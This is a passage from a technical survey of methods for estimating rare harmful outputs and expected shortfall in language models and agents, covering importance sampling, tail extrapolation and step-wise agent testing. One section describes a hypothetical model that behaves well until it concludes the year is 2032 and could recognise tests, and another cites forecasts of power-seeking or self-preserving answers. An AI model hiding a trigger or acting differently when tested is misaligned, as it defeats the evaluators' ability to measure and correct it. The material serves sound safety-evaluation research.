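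Splitting's lead has other caveats. Splitting took three to seven times as long per target as importance sampling, so the comparison did not give the methods equal running time. The reference values are also noisy, since 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four hits for a one-in-a-billion token, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Splitting no longer consistently beat the decomposition at k = 1.5 once the noisiest targets were removed.

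At k = 2, the decomposition performed best at all three model sizes because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is the safer error when setting an upper bound on ES, but this tendency was observed in three small models and may not hold for a larger one.

### The case for reading the model's internals

Importance sampling returns zero unless it finds at least one input that triggers the output. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't need such an input. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific directions at once, and we can find a feature inside the model responsible for each. If each feature is active on 1 input in 100, and the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40), which is too low for sampling to find an example in practice.

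Wu and Hilton give a case where this kind of reasoning clearly works. If a model outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit code, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code. But we can treat the codes as random and estimate the probability of getting that code at about 2^(−256).

If the loss is bounded, an outcome with probability 10^(−40) adds nothing noticeable to ES at any practical α. The Center is concerned that something too rare to find in testing could become common in use. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and recognise the test.

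Hilton proposes randomising the details that testers can't get right, such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the documents is convincing, though nobody has to find those documents. If the model's internals show that three neurons each respond to a different one of these details being right, and that all three firing together would trigger the bad behaviour, an estimator could assign the trigger a positive probability without setting it off. Developers could then reject the model or train it to lower the estimate.

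The weak point is the assumption that features fire independently. If the 20 features in the Center's example always fired in pairs, the probability would be 10^(−20), and if they all fired together, it would be 1 in 100. Sampling can show how often two features fire together on ordinary inputs, but not whether 20 do so on inputs too rare to observe.

The evidence is thin. The Center acknowledged that its approach had not beaten importance sampling, and Hilton repeated this in October 2025. Parulekar and Liu's results reverse that ranking, but both of their activation methods use only the end of the network, which reveals little about how the model reached its output. They also describe 2026 work on wide networks with random weights, in which estimates made without sampling can beat plain sampling, even for rare events. Those networks are untrained, so they have no learned trigger to detect.

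### Sampling from a less safe variant

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fixed the prompt and estimated Q, the chance that a randomly sampled answer is harmful. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. A separate model graded each answer, and a score of 0.75 or more out of 1 counted as harmful.

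When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

Sampling ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. Their proposal distribution comes from a version of the same model altered to be less cautious, which gives harmful answers far more often. Each answer's weight is a product over its tokens, just as it is over the steps of any system that acts in steps, so it can become extremely large or small. They limit this by blending the altered model with the original, or by switching to the original after the opening tokens. If the blend is half original, each token can at most double an answer's weight.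 If they also switch to the original after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 2^10, or 1,024, however long the answer is.

They tuned these choices on a tenth of the requests. The tuned proposals had the lowest error for every model, which supports their warning that an altered model that differs too much from the original gives unreliable estimates.

In the reported tests, the method matched the accuracy of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimated probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also did at least as well as plain sampling on ordinary questions that might prompt flattery or invented facts, and its advantage was larger when the bad answers were rarer.

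The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside assessors often lack. The grader gives five scores, but the estimates use only whether an answer reached 0.75, which discards information useful for estimating ES. The same weighted answers would give the probability of reaching each score, and therefore ES.

### What accuracy did the comparison test?

Angell and colleagues judged both methods by the average log ratio between their estimates and a reference of 10,000 plain samples per request. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 occurs once, on average, in that many samples, and a single occurrence gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. Agreement with the reference can therefore confirm only the rough order of magnitude of such an estimate. The reference is much more precise for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which occurs ten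 times on average. Ten occurrences give an interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

They also left out requests with no harmful answer in the reference. At a true probability of 1 in 10,000, the reference contains no harmful answer 37% of the time. When it contains at least one, its estimate averages 1.6 in 10,000, which is too high. Leaving out these requests also hides overestimates by importance sampling. If the true probability is one in a million and importance sampling gives 1 in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that the reference contains no harmful answer and the error is not counted.

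So 500 samples can replace several thousand when a rough estimate is enough, but they can't give a precise one. An estimate accurate to within 10% takes 3.8 million plain samples, and would still take about 190,000 if the 20-fold saving held.

### Extending a trend between two models

Another method, Logit Path Extrapolation, uses a less safe variant of the model but doesn't weight any answers. It blends the two models' logits in different proportions and measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, once this rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as the blend moved towards the original. The method fits a line to the blends that comply often enough to measure, then extends it to the original model to estimate its compliance rate.

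The method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, but on a different task from the one Angell and colleagues set. The test used requests with which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 tries, and measured how well each method separated those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from those with none. The score was AUROC, the chance that a request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. A method can score well even if all its estimates are ten times too low. The saving therefore applies to ranking requests, but estimating ES requires the probabilities themselves.

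The labels are also imperfect, because a request with a compliance rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being put in the group with no observed compliance.

Logit Path Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling drew samples directly from the altered model, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

The straight line was observed in one model, and it could fail to hold if there is a second kind of harmful answer. Suppose the original model gives one kind with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and this kind becomes common as we blend in the variant. The model gives another kind with a probability of 1 in 100,000, which blending doesn't change. In the blends with measurable rates, almost all the harmful answers are of the first kind, so extending the line to the original model gives an estimate of 1 in 10 million,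 about 100 times too low. An importance sampler that rarely produces the second kind will usually give too low an estimate for the same reason.

### Do the savings hold at one in a million?

The reduction in samples from importance sampling could in principle grow as the harmful output becomes rarer. Let p be the probability of that output, and let V be the variance of one weighted answer divided by p². For a given relative accuracy, importance sampling needs a number of samples proportional to V, while plain sampling needs a number proportional to 1/p, so importance sampling reduces the number of samples by a factor of 1/(pV). A 20-fold reduction at a probability of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a V of 500. If V were still 500 at 1 in a million, the reduction would be 2,000-fold, but if V grows in proportion to 1/p, it stays at 20-fold.

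We can't tell which happens from the reference of 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues report estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, but they had no way to check them. For a probability of one in a million, a reference with ten expected cases requires 10 million answers to a single request. That would be practical for a handful of requests, but all 313 would require more than 3 billion answers.

Parulekar and Liu's results are the closest test of importance sampling at such low probabilities, where it often gave an estimate of zero. They cover random inputs and single tokens, so they don't establish how well the method works for full answers to a fixed prompt. They do show that a method can work at one probability and fail at another.

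The grader's mistakes also matter more as the harm gets rarer. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a true probability of one in a million looks like about 1 in 10,000, which overstates ES a hundredfold if the harm is rarer than the tail. With 10,000 answers per request, the grader would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never did anything harmful. Olmo-3-7B's figure of 18% suggests that false alarms on its answers were rarer than this, at most about 2 in 100,000 if they were evenly spread. That upper limit is still 20 times the one-in-a-million probability we want to measure.

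Even an exact estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk when people use the model. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to make the rewordings more likely to produce harmful answers. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

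The lower figure is too small to check against their reference, and the highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high. But plain samples for the riskiest rewordings agreed with the estimates. If users used each of the 26 wordings equally often, the overall probability of harm would be at least 0.19/26, or 0.7%. At α = 0.001, ES would be about 0.001 for the original wording alone and 1 for the full set.

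## From a small test to a large deployment: extrapolating the tail

A test may contain a few thousand runs, while people may use the finished system millions of times. At α = 0.000001, a test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no tail runs. Importance sampling addresses this by producing rare failures on purpose. Tail extrapolation instead fits a curve to the worst losses in the test and extends it to rarer ones. This can work even if the test contains no severe failures, as long as the rarer losses follow the same curve.

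### The shape that most tails share

Pick a high threshold u and look only at the runs above it. In the mid-1970s Pickands, and separately Balkema and de Haan, proved that as u rises, the excesses L − u of almost any common continuous loss approach a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(L − u > y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how fast large excesses become rare. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, with ξ = 1/a for the Pareto loss used earlier. At ξ = 0 the excesses are exponential, and a negative ξ means the loss has an upper limit. ES is finite only if ξ is below 1.

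Fitting this distribution to the excesses is known as the peaks-over-threshold method. Let s be the share of runs above u. For α smaller than s, the fitted curve gives the tail quantile

v = u + (β/ξ)·((s/α)^ξ − 1)

Above v the excesses again follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with the same ξ and a scale of β + ξ(v − u). The mean of such a distribution is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, so

ES = v + (β + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

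Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, used this formula to choose between options by their estimated ES.

Suppose the threshold u marks the edge of the worst 5% of runs, the scale β is 1, and the tail probability α is 0.001. If the fitted shape parameter ξ is 0.2, the quantile v is u + 5.9 and ES is about u + 8.7. If ξ is 0.4, v is u + 9.5 and ES is about u + 17.4, so the excess of ES over the threshold doubles.

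An error of 0.2 in ξ is quite possible. The fitted shape has a standard deviation of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. A test of 2,800 runs has about 140 runs above u, which gives a 95% margin of ±0.2 at ξ = 0.2. About one such test in 40 will therefore give a fitted shape of 0.4 or more. Samples that give too high a ξ tend to give too low a β, which offsets the error a little. When the fitted ξ is 0.4, β is typically about 0.83, and the ES estimate is about u + 14.5 instead of u + 17.4, still far above the true value of u + 8.7.

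### How many runs does the fit save?

Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, give a variance for the fitted ES that includes the errors in ξ, β and u. With their formula we can compare the fit with the plain estimator. The table assumes that the generalised Pareto shape is exactly right for the worst 5% of runs, and asks for a 95% margin of 10% of the distance from u to ES:

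| α | Plain, ξ = 0.2 | Fitted, ξ = 0.2 | Plain, ξ = 0.4 | Fitted, ξ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 102,000 | 70,000 | 482,000 | 166,000 |
| 0.0001 | 693,000 | 177,000 | 4.1 million | 404,000 |
| 0.00001 | 5.6 million | 358,000 | 38 million | 791,000 |

At α = 0.001 and ξ = 0.2, the fit needs only slightly fewer runs than the plain estimator. The reduction is much larger when the tail is rarer or heavier, and Troop and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the variances of the two estimators for a standard heavy-tailed family. When ξ is 0.5 or more, the plain estimator has infinite variance, but the fit's variance stays finite.

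The values in the fitted columns grow roughly as the square of log(s/α), because every run above u helps estimate the part of the tail we can't see. Ahn and colleagues' figures for a known family of distributions grow in a similar way.

### Where to put the threshold

The theorem describes what happens as the threshold u rises, but gives no rule for how high u has to be. A high threshold leaves few excesses, so the estimate is noisy. A low one includes ordinary runs whose losses don't follow the limiting shape, which biases the estimate, and collecting more runs above the same threshold won't remove that bias.

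This trade-off is worse when the tail settles more slowly into its limiting shape. Statisticians describe the speed with a number ρ, which is zero or negative, with values nearer zero meaning slower settling. For many heavy-tailed losses, the bias in ξ is proportional to the share of runs above u, raised to the power |ρ|. Moving the threshold from the worst 20% of runs to the worst 2% therefore cuts the bias by 90% if ρ = −1, but by only 44% if ρ = −0.25. In both cases the standard deviation rises by a factor of 3.2.

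Troop and colleagues (2019) automated the choice of threshold. They tested whether the excesses over each candidate threshold fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, then used a stopping rule to pick a threshold beyond the ones that failed. Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few excesses, because a small sample will fit almost any smooth curve.

Their 2021 paper tries to remove the bias itself, which has two parts. The fitted ξ and β are off because the excesses aren't exactly generalised Pareto, and the ES formula would be off even with the best possible ξ and β. The method estimates ρ from a larger set of high losses, estimates how far the tail is from its limit at u, and uses both estimates to correct ξ and β. It then computes ES from the corrected values and subtracts an estimate of the formula's remaining error. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the result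 is unbiased for large samples. Correcting ξ and β doesn't add to their large-sample variance, and a user can set a lower threshold, which brings in more data.

Troop and colleagues tested this at α = 0.002 on 15 simulated heavy-tailed distributions, drawing 1,000 samples from each. Sample sizes ranged from 5,000 to 50,000, so the plain estimator had between 10 and 100 tail runs. On average, between 4% and 20% of the sample was above the threshold. The corrected estimator had the lowest root-mean-square error except in a few cases at the smallest sample size. The plain estimator sometimes had less bias but varied more. The correction helped most for distributions with ρ close to zero, where the uncorrected fit did worst.

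The confidence intervals were less reliable. At 50,000 samples, the 95% intervals contained the true ES about 95% of the time for most distributions, but only 73% of the time for the one with ρ = −0.25. An assessor who didn't know ρ would still have reported 95% confidence, so I would not treat these intervals as guarantees.

### Scoring how close each prompt comes to failure

A pass-or-fail harm gives no excesses to fit, and a test with no failures gives nothing to extrapolate from. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by scoring each prompt with its probability of producing a harmful answer. They call this the elicitation probability, and it is the Q of the previous section. A prompt that the model refuses on every try can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

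Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which has no upper limit, and rank the prompts by it. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score, using the ten highest scores in the test. In generalised Pareto terms, this sets ξ to zero on the new scale, which replaces the noisiest number in the fit with an assumption. They support the assumption partly with extreme value theory and partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models.

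On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 1 in a million and the worst in 1,000 has p = 1 in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the line continues like this:

| Worst prompt in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
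| Chance of a harmful answer | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give a particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

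The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. With 1,000 test prompts, it was about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 22. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the line's forecasts came within a factor of ten. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

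The forecasting method did better on other tasks, where the probabilities were larger. In one, Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model many system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude. It rose to 0.19 in the cases where a forecast is needed, when no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not. In another task, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a harmful keyword. The error was 0.17, though this needed 100 to 500 answers per prompt.

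None of these forecasts were for deployments more than about 1,000 times the size of the test. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues didn't examine what happens when users' prompts differ from the testers'.

### From the highest score to expected shortfall

The highest score among n prompts is close to the tail quantile at α = 1/n, the score that one prompt in n exceeds. ES is the average of the tail quantiles at all levels below α, so estimating it requires the whole line beyond that point.

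In the example above, suppose each prompt's loss is its chance of a harmful answer. At α = 0.001, the tail quantile is 0.0001, while ES is about 0.0012, twelve times as large. About 70% of that ES comes from prompts rarer than 1 in 10,000, and about 30% from those rarer than 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would contain about one prompt from the worst thousandth, so nearly all of the ES estimate would be extrapolation.

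An assessor usually cares about the loss of a run, where the model answers once and either does harm or doesn't. For this purpose, another of Jones and colleagues' forecasts, the aggregate risk, is closer to ES. It is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n prompts once. If p is now the overall probability of harm and α = 1/n, then as long as p is below α, ES equals p/α, or np, which is the expected number of harmful answers in n runs. The aggregate risk is then about 1 − e^(−ES), so an ES of 0.5 corresponds to an aggregate risk of 39%. When both are small, they are nearly equal.

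Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test prompts to forecast the aggregate risk for up to 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. An ES estimate made in the same way would probably be off by a similar factor when ES is small. That may be accurate enough to tell an ES of 0.0001 from one of 0.1, but not to estimate a true ES of around 0.3 to within 0.1.

### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

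Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error in the straight-line forecast into three parts by source. Like Jones and colleagues, they forecast the highest score rather than ES.

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast is noisy, because ten scores can't fix a line exactly. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from the scale of the tail. With ten scores, the noise pushes the forecast upwards on average. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as roughly a 1-in-1,000 score, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is closer to 1 in 1,800. The scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they really do, which makes the fitted line too steep.

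The tail's curvature depends on the model. If the tail is lighter than exponential on the chosen scale, the real scores fall below the extended line and the forecast is too high. If the tail is heavier, the forecast is too low.

Kinds of input missing from the test matter most for safety, because they make the forecast too low. If one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that reliably breaks the model, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of a million will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the line may describe the ordinary prompts very accurately, but it can't predict the highest scores in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that fitting a generalised Pareto distribution instead of a line doesn't help, since it uses the same ordinary prompts. The bias correction has the same weakness.

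A test can miss a kind of input by chance, as in this example, or because users send different prompts than testers do. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have very different one-in-n scores when n is large. They show this by adding a high-scoring group with a share of only 2/n. So it isn't enough to check that the test prompts look like real traffic overall.

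A limit on how much more common high scores are in deployment than in the test would be more useful. If no high score is more than ten times as common, a forecast for ten times as many prompts accounts for the shift. The forecast still has its usual errors, and someone has to justify the factor of ten.

### Toxic prompts from real users

To test the forecast on natural prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The score was the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each forecast, they fitted the line to the ten highest-scoring of 44 prompts, and they repeated each forecast 200 times.

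For each of the eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the highest real probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. These factors make the forecasts look somewhat worse than they were overall, because they come from each model's worst deployment size and from a very small test of 44 prompts.

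Results from larger tests on the same collection are more mixed. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast five other scores, such as reply length and text toxicity, from 5,000 prompts to 50,000. Four of the five forecasts were too high on average. One likely reason is that some of these scores have an upper limit, so the real tail flattens but the forecast line does not. For a score much like the offensive-word one, measured on a single small model, the average error was negative with 1,000 test prompts and positive with 5,000 and 25,000. Forecasts that erred on the safe side at one test size are therefore poor evidence that forecasts will do so at another.

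### Training the model to suit the forecast

If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

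Training a model only to reduce this squared error can make it more dangerous, because a model that fails reliably is easy to predict. In one experiment, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any part of a training update that would raise a risk score.

They tried it in two settings, each with a rare kind of input that a small test would usually miss:

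- A language model with 600 million parameters had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. The test had 44 prompts and the deployment 891. Training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that simply lowered the risk.
- An agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts had many traps. The test had 96 layouts and the deployment 1,920. Training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward. A simple correction fitted to past forecasts raised the factors to 52 and 26.

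In the password game, training reduced the forecast's typical error from a factor of 57 to a factor of 1.8, but it also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. A leak that rare no longer matters to ES, however accurate the forecast is. Training aimed only at lowering the risk lowered it by about as much, so the better forecast would have done little to improve an ES estimate for this system.

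A gentler version, meant to keep the scores near their original values, is a fairer test of the idea. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. The factor of 3.2 means the typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, shrank by a little under half.

In earlier runs on the toxic prompts, the models stopped giving usable replies and wrote mostly asterisks. These runs had seemed far more successful because squared errors fell by factors of 5 to 326 on average. The training penalised changes to the first token the model generates, but the risk score was computed at a later position, the first token of the reply itself. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence, and they recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training. In the harder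 password game, they sampled 8,064 longer answers from each version of a larger model and found 388 leaks before training and none after.

The method also needs the rare inputs at training time. Schwarzer and Niekum trained on sets large enough to contain them, then tested on new sets with the same kinds of input. Even when the test and deployment prompts came from different families, training had used samples from both. A developer who already has deployment-sized samples of every dangerous kind of prompt could measure the tail directly, so the method becomes useful later, for forecasting from new small tests of the same kinds of prompt. If a kind of attack is missing from both the training set and the test, training cannot lower its score, and the forecast can be as far below the real worst case as before.

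## Agents that act over many steps: estimating and learning under a limited budget

An agent that reviews a financial report or drives a robot takes many steps in each run, and every step uses a model call or some simulator time. Most steps occur in situations where nothing goes wrong. If the assessor can start the agent from any chosen state, they can test single steps instead of whole runs and concentrate on the steps that affect ES most. The same access reduces the model calls or simulator time needed to train an agent to have a low ES.

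### Querying one step at a time

Suppose a run has two steps. The first leads to a risky state with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing can go wrong. From the risky state, the second step fails with probability 0.1 and causes a loss of 2. At α = 0.1, ES is 2 × 0.5 × 0.1/0.1 = 1.

To estimate this, we can query each step separately, estimate the two probabilities p₁ and p₂, and compute ES as 20·p₁·p₂. An error of 0.01 in p₁ changes ES by 0.02, while the same error in p₂ changes it by 0.1. A single observation has a standard deviation of 0.5 at the first step and 0.3 at the second. Multiplying sensitivity by standard deviation gives each step a score:

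- first step: 2 × 0.5 = 1
- second step: 10 × 0.3 = 3

With n₁ and n₂ queries, the variance of the ES estimate is about 1²/n₁ + 3²/n₂. For a fixed total, this is smallest when the numbers of queries are in proportion to the scores, so the first step should get a quarter of the budget and the second three quarters. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published this allocation rule in 1934. With a budget of 1,000 steps, the choices compare like this:

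| How we spend 1,000 steps | Variance of the ES estimate |
|---|---|
| 500 full runs | 0.038 |
| 500 queries of each step | 0.020 |
| 250 queries of the first step, 750 of the second | 0.016 |

Most of the improvement here comes from querying the steps separately, and the scores add a smaller one.

Separate queries save far more when a failure needs several unlikely steps in a row. Suppose the first step goes wrong with probability 0.01 and, if it does, the second goes wrong with the same probability, so the agent fails once in 10,000 runs. For an α above 1 in 10,000, estimating ES to within 10% at 95% confidence takes 7.7 million steps in full runs but only about 152,000 separate queries. If instead the first step goes wrong once in 10,000 times and failure is then certain, we need 3.8 million queries of that step. Restarting the agent in a dangerous state helps only if the agent rarely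 reaches that state but fails fairly often from it.

### Learning the scores

The scores depend on the probabilities we are trying to estimate. Bourigault and colleagues solve this by learning them from a small first sample, in a method they call Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS). They use the word kernel for the distribution of what happens next, given the agent's current state and action. One kernel can come up at several points in a run, for example when a workflow sends the same review prompt twice. The method has four stages:

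1. Query every kernel equally often in a pilot, and fit a provisional model of the agent and its surroundings.
2. Work backwards from the last step to get the distribution of the total loss, and from that the tail quantile.
3. For each pilot observation, calculate how much it would move ES, adding up its effects at every point where the kernel comes up. The standard deviation of these effects is the kernel's score.
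4. Divide most of the remaining budget in proportion to the scores and a small part equally. Discard the pilot and compute ES from the new observations.

How often a kernel comes up and the variance of its losses are both poor predictors of its score. In one test, the agent takes a single action, picked at random from ten. Nine of the actions lose 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. The tenth loses 1 with probability 0.1 and 4/9 otherwise. All ten have the same mean loss and the same variance, but at α = 0.1 the tail quantile is 2/3, and only the tenth action can exceed it. Spending every query on the tenth action would cut the mean squared error to a tenth of what an equal split gives. TIS, which had to estimate from samples which action mattered, cut the error to 22% of the equal split's with 100 queries per action and 16% with 400.

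The pilot can also make the estimate worse. When Bourigault and colleagues spread the severe loss evenly over all ten actions, each action had a 1% chance of it, and an equal split of queries was the best choice. At 100 queries per action, TIS had about five times the error of the equal split. A pilot of 40 observations misses a 1% outcome 67% of the time, so TIS gave far too few queries to the actions whose severe loss did not appear in the pilot.

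### A walk along a cliff

CliffWalking is a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff. The floor is slippery, so each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and sideways otherwise. A fall sends the agent back to the start. The version tested had 149 kernels and runs of 20 steps. Bourigault and colleagues compared TIS with full runs and with two other ways of dividing the queries, both of which also paid for a pilot. One followed how often the agent reaches each kernel, and the other how much each kernel affects the mean. The mean squared errors at α = 0.1, in thousandths, were:

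| Queries per kernel | Full runs | By visits | By effect on the mean | TIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66 | 36 | 27 | 30 |
| 100 | 32 | 16 | 11 | 11 |
| 200 | 16 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 400 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Full runs had the same total number of steps as the other methods. At 400 queries per kernel, or about 60,000 steps, the squared error of TIS was 76% lower than that of full runs and 41% lower than that of dividing by visits. Its typical error was 51% and 23% lower, respectively. To reach the same accuracy, full runs needed two to three times as many steps.

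In all 18 variants of an inventory problem, also at α = 0.1, TIS beat both full runs and division by visits at the largest budget.

These failures are not rare, since the ES on CliffWalking corresponds to about eight falls in a 20-step run, and the full runs included about 300 tail runs. For a tail a thousand times rarer, the savings could be much larger or could disappear, depending on whether the pilot includes those rare outcomes.

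### Protecting against a poor pilot

Suppose an agent takes two steps with true scores of 1 and 3, but the rare outcome that makes the second score high doesn't appear in the pilot, so TIS estimates that score as zero. If a tenth of the budget of N queries is divided equally and the rest is allocated by estimated score, the second step gets only 5% of the queries. The variance of the estimate is then about 181/N, compared with 16/N for the best allocation.

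Bourigault and colleagues reduce this danger with anchored TIS, which averages the TIS shares with shares based on visits. If the agent takes both steps equally often, the second step now gets 27.5% of the queries and the variance falls to 34/N. With a correct pilot, anchoring raises the variance only slightly here, to 17.3/N. In general, each kernel gets at least half of what either set of shares would give it, so the variance is at most twice that of the better set.

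Anchoring won't help if the agent seldom reaches the kernel and the pilot also misses the kernel's bad outcome, because both sets of shares are then too low. The later queries can miss the outcome too. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, 400 queries of that kernel have a 96% chance of missing it. When they do, the estimate is too low and its measured error looks small, as with an importance-sampling proposal that misses a kind of failure.

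### Language models that review their own answers

Failures in tests on language models led to the anchored version. The tests used 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, each with its own workflow. The model picked one of ten answers and stated its confidence, then reviewed the answer up to five times. Its confidence determined whether it was prompted to reconsider, challenge or verify the answer. Each review prompt included only the latest answer and confidence, so each question had 91 kernels.

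With six calls per run and 400 queries per kernel, plain TIS did worse than an equal split for two of the six models. Anchored TIS had only 6% to 9% of the squared error of an equal split. But an equal split is a weak baseline here, because many of the 91 kernels are ones the agent hardly ever reaches. The error of anchored TIS ranged from about a third lower than that of full runs to about the same. With only two calls per run, full runs did best for all six models.

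The second set of workflows used FinQA, a collection of numerical questions about real financial reports. The model chose among eight candidate answers and then reviewed its choice. The loss grew with the relative error of the final answer. For Phi-4-mini, with six calls per run and about 29,000 calls per question, anchored TIS had a squared error 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than full runs, so its typical error was 1.5 to 1.8 times smaller. For Qwen3-4B, whose answers hardly varied, anchored TIS had about twice the squared error of full runs.

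The gain on FinQA doesn't seem to come from the tail scores. Bourigault and colleagues replaced them with scores for the effect on the mean and kept everything else the same. The tail scores did clearly worse than the mean scores in nine of the 12 six-call settings and clearly better in none.

They also prove why this can happen. If fewer than a fraction α of runs cause any loss, the worst fraction α contains every harmful run, and ES is the mean loss divided by α. The best way to divide queries is then the same for ES as for the mean, and the mean scores are easier to learn because they don't depend on a quantile. Many safety tests look for failures rarer than the tail level, so an assessor will often be in this position. On MMLU-Pro, where failures were more common, the tail scores beat the mean scores in 23 of 24 settings with heavy penalties for confident errors.

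The pilot is usually enough to decide which scores to use. Bourigault and colleagues suggest computing both sets of shares and choosing the tail scores if at least 21% of the queries would go to different kernels. This rule picked the better option, or one about as good, in 141 of 148 cases. Four of the seven mistakes were on FinQA with Qwen3-4B, where failures were so rare that a small pilot gave misleading scores.

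### Which agents can be tested this way?

The assessor must be able to restart the agent in a chosen state, and that state must determine the probabilities of everything that happens next. A simulator usually allows this. The language-model workflows allowed it because their prompts left out the history and the responses were so short that the researchers could compute every probability exactly and check the estimates. An agent that keeps a full transcript of its tool calls almost never returns to the same state, so its steps would share few kernels. This reuse matters a great deal. In the MMLU-Pro workflows with four or six calls, fitting a separate copy of each kernel for each stage multiplied the squared error of plain TIS by 4 to 10.

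Bourigault and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows, the error of plain TIS approaches that of the best possible allocation, even counting the pilot. The theorem assumes a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities, and a tail quantile that stays the same under small changes in those probabilities. It does not cover a sequence of ever rarer failures, so it doesn't show how the budget must grow as α shrinks. The experiments estimated ES only at α = 0.1 or 0.2.

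### Expected shortfall of the total, or at every step

When an agent is still learning how to act, it needs an objective as well as an estimate. Researchers use two that sound alike. One is the ES of the total loss, which is the quantity estimated so far. The other applies ES at every step. Starting from the last step and working backwards, it gives each state the value

V(s) = loss in s + ES of V(next state)

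so each state's value assumes that the next step turns out as badly as the worst fraction α of possibilities, and so does the step after that.

Suppose each of ten steps independently causes a loss of 1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the ES of the total loss is 2.85. Applying ES at each step instead gives 10, because this treats every step as going wrong, which happens on average once in 10 billion runs.

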